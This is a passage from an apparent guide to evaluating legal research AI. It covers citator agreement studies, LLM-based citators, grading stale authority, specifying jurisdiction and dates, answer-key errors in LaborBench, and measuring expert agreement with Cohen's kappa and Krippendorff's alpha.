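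This is a fair criticism of how the vendors present their labels, but the choice is less stark than Hellyer suggested. A citator could be reliable about whether a court overruled a case and idiosyncratic about whether a remark amounts to criticism. When Demir and Canbaz (2026) reused Hellyer's data in *Validate Your Authority*, they had 329 relationships left after removing those marked as ambiguous, which implies that Hellyer had marked about 28, or 8%. That is close to the share of arguable documents in Grossman and Cormack's study of email review, and far too small to explain why the citators disagreed 85% of the time.

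### What the sample leaves out

Hellyer's sample included a relationship only if at least one citator had labeled it negative. It therefore omits any overruling that all three missed, which makes every citator look better than it is. Pooling search results has the same weakness.

The same rule makes agreement between the citators look worse. Most later citations of a case are routine, and none of the three citators would give them a negative label. If later courts cited the 73 decisions 5,000 times in all, the citators would agree on the 4,643 citations that none of them flagged and the 53 that all of them flagged, which makes 94% agreement instead of 15%. Both figures are correct, but the 94% mostly reflects easy cases, and a lawyer who sees a warning wants to know how often another citator would confirm it.

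An evaluator can deal with both problems by reading a random sample of the citations that nobody flagged. If a lawyer reads 200 of the 4,643 and finds two negative ones, the best estimate is that the citators missed about 46. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 6 to 165, so a sample this small mainly shows whether the citators missed many negative citations.

Groundless flags seem to have been uncommon. Demir and Canbaz could obtain the full text of the later opinion for 239 of the relationships between cases that Hellyer examined. In ten of these (4%), at least one citator had flagged negative treatment, but Hellyer had found that the later court did not treat the earlier case negatively.

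### Comparing flags without reading the cases

Some comparisons of citators never check whether the signals are correct. For LexisNexis' *Shepard's Signal™ vs. Westlaw® KeyCite®* (2026), the company's researchers searched Westlaw for "admissibility of evidence" and took the first 1,000 cases that both services held. Shepard's showed a signal on 98.7% of them, while KeyCite showed no flag on 77.3%.

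Most of that difference comes from Shepard's blue and green signals, which mark neutral analysis or positive treatment and have no equivalent in KeyCite. Shepard's put them on 72% of the cases. It put warnings on 26.6% of the cases, compared with 22.7% for KeyCite. The extra warnings could reflect real problems that KeyCite missed, or they could be groundless, but nobody read the opinions to check.

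LexisNexis also reports that the two services marked almost the same share of cases as no longer good law, 2.6% and 2.4%, but not how many of those cases both services marked. Services with similar totals can still differ widely on individual cases. KeyCite gave a yellow flag to all 116 cases in Kirschenfeld's sample, while Shepard's marked 52 of them red, 20 orange and 37 yellow, and gave seven no negative signal.

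Overlap is therefore more informative than totals. John Rizner, who leads work on a rival citator at the legal software company Filevine, looked up *Freedom Mortgage Corp. v. Engel* in Westlaw and Lexis and counted negative treatment in published opinions. Legal Tech Monitor reports that Westlaw listed 28 cases and Lexis 13, with an overlap of about 41%. These figures fit 12 shared cases out of 29, which would mean that a lawyer using only Lexis missed 16 and a lawyer using only Westlaw missed one. One case chosen by a competitor is weak evidence, but Mart, whose comparison of search tools found similarly little overlap, also compared the citators' results for 90 cases in 2013 and found that only 33% of the citing cases appeared in both. Mart checked whether the citing cases were relevant to a point of law, not whether the labels were correct, so the study supports using both services but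 doesn't show which to believe.

### Automated citators

Software can now do the editors' work, with varying sophistication. An early version of Fastcase's Bad Law Bot searched for the standard phrases, such as "overruled by", that judges attach to citations. Fastcase staff looked up 3,800 of the cases it had identified as negative, and KeyCite had given 91% of them a red flag, 6% a yellow flag and 3% no flag. So the phrases were a good sign of negative treatment, at least by KeyCite's standards. Because the staff checked only cases the program had identified, they couldn't tell how many overruled cases it had missed.

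Newer citators use language models. LawNext's *New Citators from vLex and Paxton* (2024) covered two launches in one week, and Filevine followed in 2026. A lawyer using Filevine's citator highlights a passage instead of looking up a whole case. The software follows the chain of citations and separately searches for later opinions with similar reasoning. Language models then analyze the likely conflicts. The similarity search can find a decision that contradicts an earlier one *sub silentio*, meaning without mentioning it, which a citator that relies only on citations can't do.

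Filevine's test of this ability sensibly took its reference answers from judges rather than from a competing product. According to TechBuzz (2026), the company looked for opinions in which a court said that one earlier case had overruled another, and checked whether each citator had caught it. Filevine's tool found about 94% of the overrulings on which Westlaw and Lexis agreed. It also found nearly all of the overrulings in which the overruling opinion never mentioned the earlier case, while the older citators found almost none.

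These were small internal tests that measured only recall. A tool that looks for similar reasoning may well report many conflicts that don't exist, so the rate of false warnings is just as important. The tests also left out overrulings that no judge has yet remarked on. Checking a single passage creates a new risk as well, because a lawyer who checks one holding might not learn that a court had reversed the case on another, as Rizner confirmed to Legal Tech Monitor. The company thought that highlighting the full opinion would probably catch this, but had not tested it.

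Demir and Canbaz ran a more detailed test, asking four language models to label Hellyer's 239 relationships. They accepted any label that Hellyer had considered acceptable, and 46 of the relationships had more than one. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with five broad categories, getting 79.1% right, and GPT-5-mini did best with the detailed labels, getting 67.7% right. Both models date from 2025 and newer ones have overtaken them, so the method is now more useful than the scores.

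The 79.1% is less impressive given that a program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would score 65%. That answer was acceptable for 156 of the 239 relationships. Gemini's result on the most serious category is more informative. It missed nine of the 30 relationships in which a court had overruled, reversed or otherwise invalidated the earlier case, or had noted that another court had done so. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the models saw whole opinions or only the paragraphs discussing the earlier case, which affects how hard the task was because a real citator has to find those paragraphs.

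Some of the models' mistakes were clear. In one, a court corrected a claimant's overbroad reading of *Kail v. Heckler*, and the model treated this as narrowing *Kail* itself. Other answers marked wrong were defensible. A bankruptcy court refused to follow the rule in *In re Matthews* because it led to "unintended and inequitable results". The model labeled this as criticism and the answer key labeled it "not followed", but the court had done both.

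The Free Law Project, a nonprofit that publishes court opinions, is building a larger answer key for automated citators. According to Gao's *Citator Expert Annotation Project*, two legal experts read each opinion and label its negative treatment of the cases it cites, and a third expert decides if they disagree. The project sorts the labels by severity and by whether the citing and cited cases belong to the same chain of appeals. When Gao wrote, volunteers had analyzed more than 7,600 citations in over 180 Supreme Court cases, and nearly 4,000 of those citations had final labels.

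This design avoids the gap in Hellyer's sample because the experts start from the opinions rather than from what commercial citators flagged. It still can't capture silent overrulings, which involve no citation. The project labels a citation "ambiguous" when its experts can't reach consensus. Gao doesn't report how often the first two readers agreed. The project would need to publish the agreement rate and the original votes, because a final label looks equally certain whether two experts chose it independently or a third had to break a tie.

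### A severity scale for stale authority

Because some wrong labels matter more than others, Demir and Canbaz scored each treatment from 1 to 5. A neutral citation is 1, a noted conflict between courts 2, limiting or distinguishing 3, criticizing or questioning 4, and invalidating 5. A model's error is the average difference between the scores of its labels and those of the correct labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error of 0.39 with the broad categories.

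This measure improves on plain accuracy, but it isn't ideal for grading legal answers. A model is two points off whether it calls an overruled case or a neutral citation "distinguished". The first mistake could defeat a client's argument, while the second wastes a few minutes of reading. The average also rewards safe guesses. If graders measured the distance to the nearest acceptable label, a program that always answered "distinguished" would be off by at most about 0.6 points on average, and one of the models tested did worse.

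A grader of AI answers can instead check what had happened, by the date of the answer, to the specific point the response cited the case for. The examples in this scale are invented.

| Level | Standing of the point the response relies on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | It had lost its force in the relevant court | The state supreme court rejected the test for noncompetes that the response applies |
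| 3 | Its force was in serious doubt | The same court questioned the test but left it in place |
| 2 | It stood, but later courts had narrowed it or split over it in a way that affects the user | Appeals courts now apply the test only to executives, and the user is a nurse |
| 1 | It stood, and the negative treatment concerned something else | The supreme court overruled the case's separate ruling on damages |
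| 0 | No negative treatment, or the response described it correctly | The response cites the old test and explains that it no longer applies |

The grader assigns the level based on the later opinions, not a citator's label. A response that relied on *Brandenburger*'s fee rule in federal court after the Supreme Court's decision would make a level 4 error, although both citators used milder labels and KeyCite's flag was only yellow. A red flag may still lead to level 1 if the later court overruled the case on another issue. To find the later opinions, the grader should run at least two citators and search the controlling court's recent decisions on the same issue, in case one changed the law without citing the older case.

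The grader should separately record each false alarm and whether the case it concerned was important to the answer. A tool that warned about every case would get a perfect score on the scale alone, because it would never rely on stale authority without a warning. But wrongly telling the worker's lawyer to abandon a controlling decision can do as much damage as relying on an overruled case.

Reporting the number of errors at each level is better than adding up the points, because twenty errors at level 1 and five at level 4 both total 20 points, but no lawyer would regard them as equally bad. Two graders should score each case separately. If their scores are one level apart, they may differ about how serious a court's doubts were, and the report can give both scores. If one chooses level 4 and the other level 1, one of them has probably overlooked a decision or misread which point it concerned,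 and they should check the case again.

The scale also works for statutes and regulations. A response telling the worker in December 2026 that the FTC's national ban voids the noncompete would be a level 4 error. A response that mentions the ban and adds that a court blocked it and the agency later removed it would score 0.

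## Fixing the jurisdiction and the date of a question

A precedent can be good law in one court but not in another, or in May but not in September. A grader therefore can't apply the severity scale, or any answer key, until the question specifies the court and the date. An evaluator can state both and test whether the system gets the law right, or leave one out on purpose and test whether the system points out the omission. The two tests need different grading rules.

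### What a gradable question states

The worker's question about the noncompete clause might become:

> An employee in Minnesota signed a twelve-month noncompete on June 1, 2023, and resigned in November 2026. Would a Minnesota trial court enforce it? Answer as of December 1, 2026, and mention any change that lawmakers, an agency or a court has adopted but that has not yet taken effect.

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise includes an answer date in questions where the law may change. Jurisdiction also causes problems. The law firm Allens found that models sometimes applied overseas law to Australian questions. In Vals AI's *Industry Reports*, scores were 14 points lower on average when a question involved more than one jurisdiction.

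The court matters because a trial judge must follow rulings that a higher court is free to reject. If two federal appeals courts disagree, a trial judge must follow their own circuit's ruling, while the Supreme Court may side with either. Naming the court also settles whose rules determine which state's law applies when two states' laws conflict, as in the DraftKings dispute.

Many questions need both an answer date, to establish what law exists, and an event date, to establish which version applies. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, give the example of a German police officer who ordered a blood test on a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking an available judge. The order was unlawful. An amendment that took effect on August 24, 2017 allows police to order such tests themselves, but it doesn't cover the earlier event.

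Pending legal changes need an explicit grading rule because they can matter to the user before they take effect, as the FTC's noncompete ban did in May 2024. A sensible default is to grade the conclusion on the law in force on the answer date. The answer should also have to mention any officially adopted change that would soon affect the user. Mentioning bills and rumors should be optional, since requiring it would reward long lists.

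The answers to some questions also depend on facts other than jurisdiction and date. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, imagine someone who lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. The deadline is ordinarily 30 days, but it is 60 when a federal agency is a party. They recommend recording the stage of the case and the type of user along with the jurisdiction, court and date.

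For a fully specified question, the grader compares the response with the reference answer for the court and dates in the question. The grader marks a response wrong if it applies the law of another state or period, even if it would be correct for that state or period. A response gets no credit for asking for a fact that the question already contains.

### Leaving a fact out on purpose

People who ask for legal help often don't know which facts matter. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Yang and colleagues in which, 41.1% of the time, models silently assumed facts missing from the question and answered. A benchmark made up only of complete questions can't detect this.

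When a question leaves out a fact, the omission has to look natural. The question-writing instructions in *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark on Canadian law, forbid any hint that a fact is missing. For example, a question may ask whether a minister's direction is enforceable, but not "what critical fact is missing". *LexPilot* (2026), which covers Chinese civil cases, instead tells the model to choose between predicting the outcome and asking for a missing fact. This tests whether a model can spot a gap when told to look for one, which is easier than noticing it unprompted.

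Graders also need a rule for responses that both answer the question and ask the user one. *LexPilot* classifies such a response by whichever strategy dominates, but the most useful reply to the worker does both: "California would almost certainly void the clause. Most other states would ask whether its length and area are reasonable. Where did you work?" Taranukhin and Shwartz use separate labels for answering, narrowing, asking, warning, correcting a false premise and declining, so one response can receive several. They also cap the credit for a response that asks a good question but overclaims, and for one that refuses everything when it could have given a narrower answer.

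*AbstentionBench* (2025) accepts either a request for clarification or a rounded statement of several perspectives. For legal questions this is too generous unless the response identifies what is missing, because "it depends on many factors" could pass. A stricter rule for a question with no state would be:

| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Names the missing state and correctly explains how the answer varies | 2 |
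| Only asks for the state, or states an assumption and answers correctly under it | 1 |
| Answers as if the state were known, or hedges without naming what is missing | 0 |

The last row applies even if the guess matches the worker's state. If the system can hold a conversation, the evaluator can supply the missing fact when asked and grade the next reply as an answer to a complete question.

Each question that omits the jurisdiction or date should be paired with a complete version, because otherwise a system that always asks for clarification will score well. The evaluator should report how often the system flagged the missing information in the incomplete questions and how often it answered the complete ones without asking unnecessary questions. Averaging these rates with scores for legal knowledge would hide which of them was low.

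### One response in seven settings

Suppose a system tells the worker, "Yes, your former employer can enforce the clause if its length and area are reasonable." The grade depends on facts outside the response:

| State and signing date | Answer date | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2022 | December 1, 2026 | Wrong | State law voids the clause however reasonable it is |
| Minnesota, June 1, 2023 | December 1, 2026 | Right | The clause predates the state's ban |
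| Minnesota, August 1, 2023 | December 1, 2026 | Wrong | The ban covers the clause |
| Florida, 2026, worker earning over twice the county wage | December 1, 2026 | Incomplete | Courts must presume clauses under the new statute enforceable |
| A state with a reasonableness test, 2022 | May 15, 2024 | Incomplete | The FTC had issued a national ban that no court had yet blocked |
| The same state, 2022 | December 1, 2026 | Right | The FTC has removed its rule |
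| No state given | December 1, 2026 | 0 of 2 points | The response doesn't say that the answer varies by state |

The two Minnesota rows have the same answer date, so an answer key that recorded only that date would grade one of them incorrectly.

### Models that apply the wrong version of a law

Models sometimes apply an outdated rule because the law changed after their training, and sometimes apply the current rule to events that an older rule governs.

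Prior and colleagues tested both with 312 questions on German statutes. A model drafted 697 questions, and legal experts rejected more than half. In one question, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The objection is valid because an amendment on January 1, 2025 removed the need for a signed letter. On 115 questions about legal changes made after its training, GPT-5.1 without search reached the right outcome 40% of the time, but its reasoning was never fully correct. Many of the questions have only two possible outcomes, so a grader who checked only the outcome would have credited lucky guesses.

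Searching a database limited to the versions of the law in force on the relevant date gave correct outcomes 83% of the time, compared with 47% for ordinary web search. The test favored the database because every question contained a date for the software to extract. On questions about older law, web search did much worse when the events took place before late 2014, probably because it tends to return current versions.

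*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger preference for new law. Its dataset contains 51,956 Chinese judgments from the years after the Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021. Half applied the Code and half applied the older law, which still governed earlier events. Nine models read the facts and claims from samples of these cases and had to name the provisions that applied. All scored above 0.70 out of 1 when the Code governed and below 0.25 when the older law did.

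Lack of knowledge doesn't explain this, since the models were 88–100% accurate at identifying which statute a provision came from and over 80% accurate on the rules for choosing between versions. Tests of isolated knowledge, such as the tasks in *LexKairos* (2026) that ask when a statute took effect, may therefore overstate how well a model handles a real case. A general reminder to consider the timing of events raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on older-law cases from about 0.14 to about 0.5, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached only about 0.1. An evaluator should therefore state the dates as plain facts and leave out any such reminder, unless the product being tested adds one.

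The damage looks much smaller in *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), which gave 13 models the correct sections of Thai law but replaced the text in force at the time of the decision with the current text. On amended sections, this lowered scores by an average of 0.25 points out of 10. Scores fell by 0.45 points on the 428 questions where the rule had changed, but the average includes 331 questions where only the wording had changed and scores didn't fall. The models also didn't have to find the right provision, and graders scored their reasoning as a whole. The small loss therefore doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, who scored the choice of version directly.

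### LaborBench and its answer key

LaborBench tests jurisdiction with 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in the 50 US states. One asks whether a state may deduct food stamp overpayments from unemployment benefits, and the answer is yes for Alabama but no for Alaska. The answer key comes from a US Department of Labor compilation that takes a team of federal attorneys more than six months to prepare.

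In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) used it to compare the survey tools in Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI with STARA, a research system that some of them helped build. STARA splits a state's code into provisions, attaches the relevant definitions and cross-references, and uses a language model to identify the provisions that answer the question. In the results below, precision and recall are calculated for the "yes" answers, and F1 is their harmonic mean.

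| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 50% | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| Best earlier retrieval system | 66% | 57% | 81% | 67% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% | 64% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% | 41% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% | 81% |
| STARA, corrected key | 92% | 94% | 89% | 91% |

The paper's text gives different baselines: an F1 of 73% for always answering "yes" and an accuracy of 70% for the earlier retrieval system. The table's F1 scores follow from its precision and recall, but its first row doesn't fit the error counts. STARA answered "yes" to 181 questions for which the key says "no". With STARA's 76% precision and 87% recall, this implies that the key has about 660 "yes" answers, or 40% of the questions. Westlaw AI's 596 such errors imply almost the same share. Always answering "yes" would then be 40% accurate, and always answering "no"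 would be about 60% accurate, which is better than Westlaw AI and slightly worse than Lexis+ AI. The same figures imply that STARA missed about 86 provisions, while the text reports 69.

Of the two commercial tools, Westlaw AI answered "yes" far too often and Lexis+ AI missed most of the provisions. Westlaw AI accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut definitions they gave the other systems. Lexis+ AI changed its answer to 12 of 24 questions when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all 50, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%. A report on such a tool should include the number of jurisdictions each query covered.

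When the researchers checked STARA's 181 apparent false positives against the statutes, they found 135 correct provisions that the Department's attorneys had missed. Correcting the answer key raised STARA's accuracy to 92%.

That figure can't be compared with the commercial tools' 58% and 64%, because the researchers systematically rechecked only STARA's apparent errors. In a sample covering three types of question, they found that seven of STARA's nine apparent false positives were correct, as were three of eight for Lexis+ AI and five of 47 for Westlaw AI. This suggests that the other tools had also found provisions missing from the key. But correcting the key could also lower a tool's score. Lexis+ AI gave only 97 "yes" answers that the original key marked wrong, so it must have answered "no" to at least 38 of the 135 questions whose answer changed to "yes", and would lose credit for those.

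Until someone rescores all three tools on the same corrected key, the fair comparison is therefore between their scores on the original, flawed key, which are 83%, 64% and 58%. The 92% is also uncertain, because nobody systematically rechecked the questions on which STARA and the Department agreed.

Of STARA's 46 remaining false positives, 44 were reasoning errors, and many of these arose because the questions didn't say whether expired rules count. State codes often keep old rules in print. STARA's statement that Indiana calculates benefits from a worker's highest-paid quarter is true only of claims filed before July 2012. Vermont's code prints two wage tests for extended benefits, one after the other. For benefit years that began before March 7, 1993, total wages had to be at least 1.5 times wages in the highest-paid quarter. For later years, total wages must exceed 40 times the weekly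 benefit. A worker who earned $14,000, including $10,000 in the highest-paid quarter, and whose weekly benefit was $300 would fail the first test and pass the second.

The questions also didn't specify which types of legal authority counted. The Department included regulations and official interpretations, while STARA searched only statutes, so some of STARA's misses reflect its narrower scope rather than a failure to understand the law.

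### Keeping an answer key current

An answer key that was correct when written can also become wrong. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined five popular benchmarks of general knowledge. By July 2025, 24–64% of the answers to their time-sensitive questions were out of date. One key still listed China as the most populous country. Depending on the model and benchmark, 8–24% of responses to these questions were up to date but marked wrong. These figures are approximate because the software that looked up current answers was right only about 90% of the time.

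Legal answer keys may age more slowly. Two years after building an earlier Thai benchmark, Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that 2.3% of its citations no longer matched the current text of the law. The rate depends heavily on the subject, and a set of questions about noncompetes would have aged much faster. They also audited 53 legal benchmarks and found that only ten gave a full date for every item. The German and Chinese tests described above are among the 53, and both grade which version of the law a model used, so Akarajaradwong and colleagues' claim that none of them does is too strong.

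A question's wording affects whether its answer goes out of date. *HoH* (2025) separates questions that specify a time from questions about the present. The answer to "Is the clause enforceable?" has to be updated whenever the law changes, unlike the answer to "Was the clause enforceable on December 1, 2026?" Questions that specify a date still need updating if the benchmark is meant to measure knowledge of current law.

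Each item should have a review date that reflects how soon its answer is likely to change. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) labels general questions by how soon their answers are likely to change, and records whether the expected pace depends on circumstances. A legal evaluator might review a long-settled rule once a year and a rule under appeal every month. A question about the FTC's noncompete rule would have needed three new answers within two years.

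A question should be reviewed at once when a law is amended or repealed, a new law takes effect, an order blocks a rule, or a controlling court rules on the point. The text of statutes alone won't show all of these changes. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that legal databases should record court interpretations as dated events that affect what the law means, and calls this an unsolved design problem. Until databases do this, the evaluator can set citator alerts for every authority in the key and search for silent overrulings at each review.

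How to fix a wrong reference answer depends on why it is wrong. If it was wrong from the start, as with the Department of Labor's omissions, the evaluator should correct it and rescore every system. If the law changed, the old answer is still correct for its date. Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend keeping the old item as a test of historical law, saving the sources as they stood then, and adding a new item for the new date. The evaluator should remove an undated item from the current test, and can either retire it or add its original date.

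Old answers also help diagnose errors. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, stores each old answer beside the new one and includes questions whose answers didn't change. A grader can then tell whether a system gave the old answer or made some other mistake, and can use the unchanged questions to check whether it knows little about the subject. Questions that test for outdated answers should be open-ended, because a 2025 study by Nakshatri and colleagues, cited in *ViAdminShift*, found that models often picked the current answer from a list but gave an outdated one in their own words.

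Old items also become harder for tools that search the live web, because the results increasingly describe later law. A response that gives the correct answer for the stated date and adds that the law has since changed should get full credit. A response that applies the later law is wrong. When a tool's score on old items falls from year to year, the evaluator should check what the tool's searches returned before concluding that the model got worse.

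## Building an answer key with a panel of experts

Once a question specifies the court and the dates, someone has to write its reference answer. Using one lawyer costs less than using several, but the answer key would then mix settled law with that lawyer's mistakes and personal views. Asking several experts exposes these mistakes and views, provided the evaluator finds out why the experts' answers differ.

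Suppose an evaluator asks five employment lawyers whether a trial court in their state, which tests noncompetes for reasonableness, would enforce an eighteen-month, fifty-mile noncompete against a regional sales manager. Each lawyer answers alone, then reads the authorities and reasons the others gave and answers again. In this invented example, the second round reverses the result:

| Lawyer | First answer | Main reason | Confidence | Second answer |
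|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | An appeals court enforced a two-year ban on a sales manager | 80% | Yes |
| B | Yes | The same decision | 70% | Yes |
| C | No | Assumed that the employer had laid the manager off | 75% | Yes, if the manager resigned |
| D | No | Relied on a decision that a higher court has overruled | 90% | Yes |
| E | No | Thinks fifty miles restricts a salesperson's livelihood too much | 60% | No |

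A majority vote on the first answers would have put "no" in the key. But C had assumed a fact that the question left out, and D, the most confident of the five, had made a mistake. Only E still disagrees after seeing the same materials. The question is therefore contested, and the evaluator should keep E's answer alongside the majority's.

### Choosing experts and recording their answers

Panel members should practice in the relevant field and jurisdiction. Zanoli, Barbini and colleagues (2023), in *Annotators-in-the-loop*, recruited nine Italian lawyers with 3 to 23 years of experience to mark the parts of court judgments. They advised caution about the common practice of using law students, partly because it is hard to establish how much students know. Van Dijck, Aguilera and Chakravarthy (2024), however, in *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation*, had eight law students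 label obligations, exceptions and other elements in 200 provisions. Training alone took each student four to eight hours a week for three months, which few practicing lawyers could spare.

The panel should also include both lawyers who represent employers and lawyers who represent workers, since each group may find the position its clients usually take more reasonable. Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) also chose experts with varied professional and intellectual backgrounds for *NewsBench*, a test of AI answers about politics and current events.

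Two experts are too few to show which questions are contested. If one specialist in five rejects the majority view, two specialists picked at random will still agree 68% of the time, and the question will look settled. Five specialists will all agree only 33% of the time. It is cheaper to have two experts answer every question than five, and three more can then answer the questions on which the first two disagree, plus a random sample of the rest.

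Each expert should record an answer, the authorities behind it, any assumptions and a confidence level, without seeing the other answers or any AI response. The confidence levels help the evaluator decide what to review. In *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023), annotators classified the reasoning in court opinions, and the team discussed and then voted on every paragraph that an annotator had marked as low-confidence. But confidence is a poor way to weight votes, as lawyer D shows.

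Before the second round, the evaluator should add relevant authorities that the tested tools found, because expert panels miss some, as the omissions in the Labor Department's compilation show. The evaluator should also hide names and vote counts so that nobody defers to a senior colleague. Van Dijck and colleagues went further and told the students where they disagreed but not what anyone else had written. Agreement still rose in most categories, which suggests that many of the first labels were slips.

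Repeating a few questions some weeks later shows how consistent each expert is. When the students relabeled 20 provisions, one of them agreed with their own earlier "if-then" labels no more often than chance. That student had agreed well with the others in the main exercise, so carelessness probably wasn't the cause. Van Dijck and colleagues concluded that the annotators found more than one label justified.

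### Cohen's kappa

The evaluator should measure agreement on the first answers, before the experts influence one another. The same calculation works when experts grade AI responses.

Suppose two lawyers each grade 100 responses as pass or fail. They both pass 60 and both fail 20. Lawyer A alone passes another 12, and lawyer B alone passes another 8. Their raw agreement is .80.

Some of that agreement could arise by chance. A passes 72% of the responses and B passes 68%. If they assigned those grades at random, they would both pass .72 × .68 = .49 of the responses and both fail .28 × .32 = .09, so they would agree on .58. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining possible agreement they achieved:

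κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (.80 − .58) ÷ (1 − .58) ≈ .52

In another set of 100 responses, nearly all are good. The lawyers agree more often, but kappa falls by more than half:

| | Mixed responses | Mostly good responses |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 60 | 88 |
| Both fail | 20 | 2 |
| Only A passes | 12 | 5 |
| Only B passes | 8 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | .80 | .90 |
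| Chance agreement | .58 | .87 |
| Kappa | .52 | .23 |

Each lawyer passes 93% of the mostly good responses, and two people who passed 93% at random would agree 87% of the time. The lawyers' agreement was three percentage points above that chance level, out of a possible 13.

The low kappa does reflect a real weakness. Of the 40 responses that at least one lawyer failed in the mixed set, both failed 20. In the mostly good set, both failed only two of 12. The lawyers agree about good responses but seldom about bad ones, which the evaluator most needs them to catch.

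Kappa is also unstable when failures are rare. If the lawyers had both failed two of the ten responses they split on, leaving four splits each way, kappa would have doubled to .46. A report should therefore give the four counts alongside the coefficient, and shouldn't compare kappas from sets with very different pass rates.

The same pattern appears in real legal data. Van Dijck and colleagues' students had an observed agreement of .89 on clauses that give someone a power, but a chance-corrected agreement of only .25. For prohibitions, the figures were .95 and .49. Both categories were rare, so most of the observed agreement was about text that plainly didn't belong in them.

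### When to use Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa compares two graders who have graded the same responses. Krippendorff's alpha also covers larger panels and missing grades:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement is the average difference between grades that different people gave to the same response. Expected disagreement is the average difference between any two grades drawn from the whole set. For the two sets above, alpha is .53 and .24, almost the same as kappa.

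Alpha is needed when a panel shares the work, so that lawyers A, B and C grade one response and B, D and E grade the next. It also suits ordered grades, such as the five-level severity scale for stale authority, because the evaluator can give larger disagreements more weight. With squared distances, a split between levels 4 and 3 counts as 1, and one between levels 4 and 1 counts as 9. Weighted kappa does the same for two graders.

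Fleiss' kappa, another coefficient for three or more graders, requires the same number of grades for every response and treats all disagreements alike. When those conditions hold, the choice between alpha and Fleiss' kappa hardly matters. The two are identical to two decimal places throughout van Dijck and colleagues' results.

A common rule of thumb treats an alpha of .80 as reliable and .67 as good enough for tentative conclusions. Evaluators can reasonably apply this rule to clerical tasks, such as checking whether a response cites a statute. On contested questions, however, a low alpha may accurately reflect that the law is unsettled.

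### Finding the cause of each disagreement

The coefficient doesn't show how to handle a disagreement, so the evaluator has to read the experts' reasons. If an expert concedes a mistake, the evaluator corrects the answer. If the experts assumed different facts, the evaluator adds the missing fact to the question and asks everyone again. If a controlling authority decides the point but an expert still disagrees, a senior lawyer can settle the disagreement. If no authority decides it, or the answer depends on a value judgment, the evaluator keeps the competing answers and the reasons for each.

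Medical research supports fixing the question first. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, studied a benchmark in which physicians judge whether AI responses meet particular criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. When other physicians had tagged a question as missing information or ambiguously worded, the graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was medical, and on 13.2% where there was no uncertainty.

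The physicians were grading responses, not choosing treatments, so they may still disagree about medically uncertain cases. Two physicians who would choose different treatments may agree that a response described the uncertainty well. Lawyers might likewise agree on how good an answer to a contested question is. The tags also explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so better questions would leave most of the disagreement in place. Replacing unusual graders would achieve even less. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the grades of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points.

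Experts may also agree on the facts but differ over how strictly to grade. Wilde and colleagues asked specialists with fact-checking experience whether individual claims in AI responses were true, and their agreement was low (alpha = .39). The reasons they recorded showed that most disagreements were about strictness. For example, they could reasonably differ over whether the evidence supported a claim about what "most states" say about the UN Security Council. A legal panel might split similarly over "courts usually enforce noncompetes" if judges often shorten the clauses before enforcing them.

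When experts disagree about how strictly to grade, a clearer grading rule may fix the problem, but taking another vote won't. When Wilde and colleagues revised their guidelines for classifying sources, alpha rose from .74 to .82. Written rules don't always help, since their guidelines for factual claims had also been revised before the specialists reached an alpha of .39.

### Four ways to settle a disagreement

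Evaluators usually settle the remaining disagreements in one of four ways, each of which loses something:

| Method | What it discards |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | The minority's answer and everyone's reasons |
| Senior adjudicator | The panel's votes, and any sign that another senior lawyer might decide differently |
| Discussion to consensus | The experts' independence, and any record of who gave way |
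| Full distribution of answers | The single reference answer that ordinary scoring needs |

Voting takes little effort, and *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) calls it a strong baseline. It works best when mistakes are random, because different people's mistakes then tend to cancel out. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) distinguishes random variation from systematic disagreement, in which a group with a distinct perspective loses every vote. If four of five panelists are lawyers who represent employers, the one who represents workers will be outvoted on most close questions, however good the arguments are.

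The final label also doesn't show whether the vote was close or unanimous. For *Swiss4Arg* (2026), a dataset of arguments in Switzerland's national languages, twelve annotators labeled text as a claim, a premise or neither. They were unanimous on only about 30% of these labels, and a majority vote settled nearly all the others.

A senior adjudicator can correct errors that a vote would keep, but can also remove real disagreement. When van Dijck and colleagues' students revised their own labels, agreement on prohibitions rose from an alpha of .49 to .71. It then reached .98 after one of the researchers corrected whatever seemed to break the guidelines. The researchers doubted that mistakes alone could explain such a jump and thought the arbiter had probably applied a personal interpretation. An adjudicator should therefore give written reasons and be free to decide that two answers are both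 defensible. The arbiter for *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), by contrast, had to pick one of the annotators' proposed labels.

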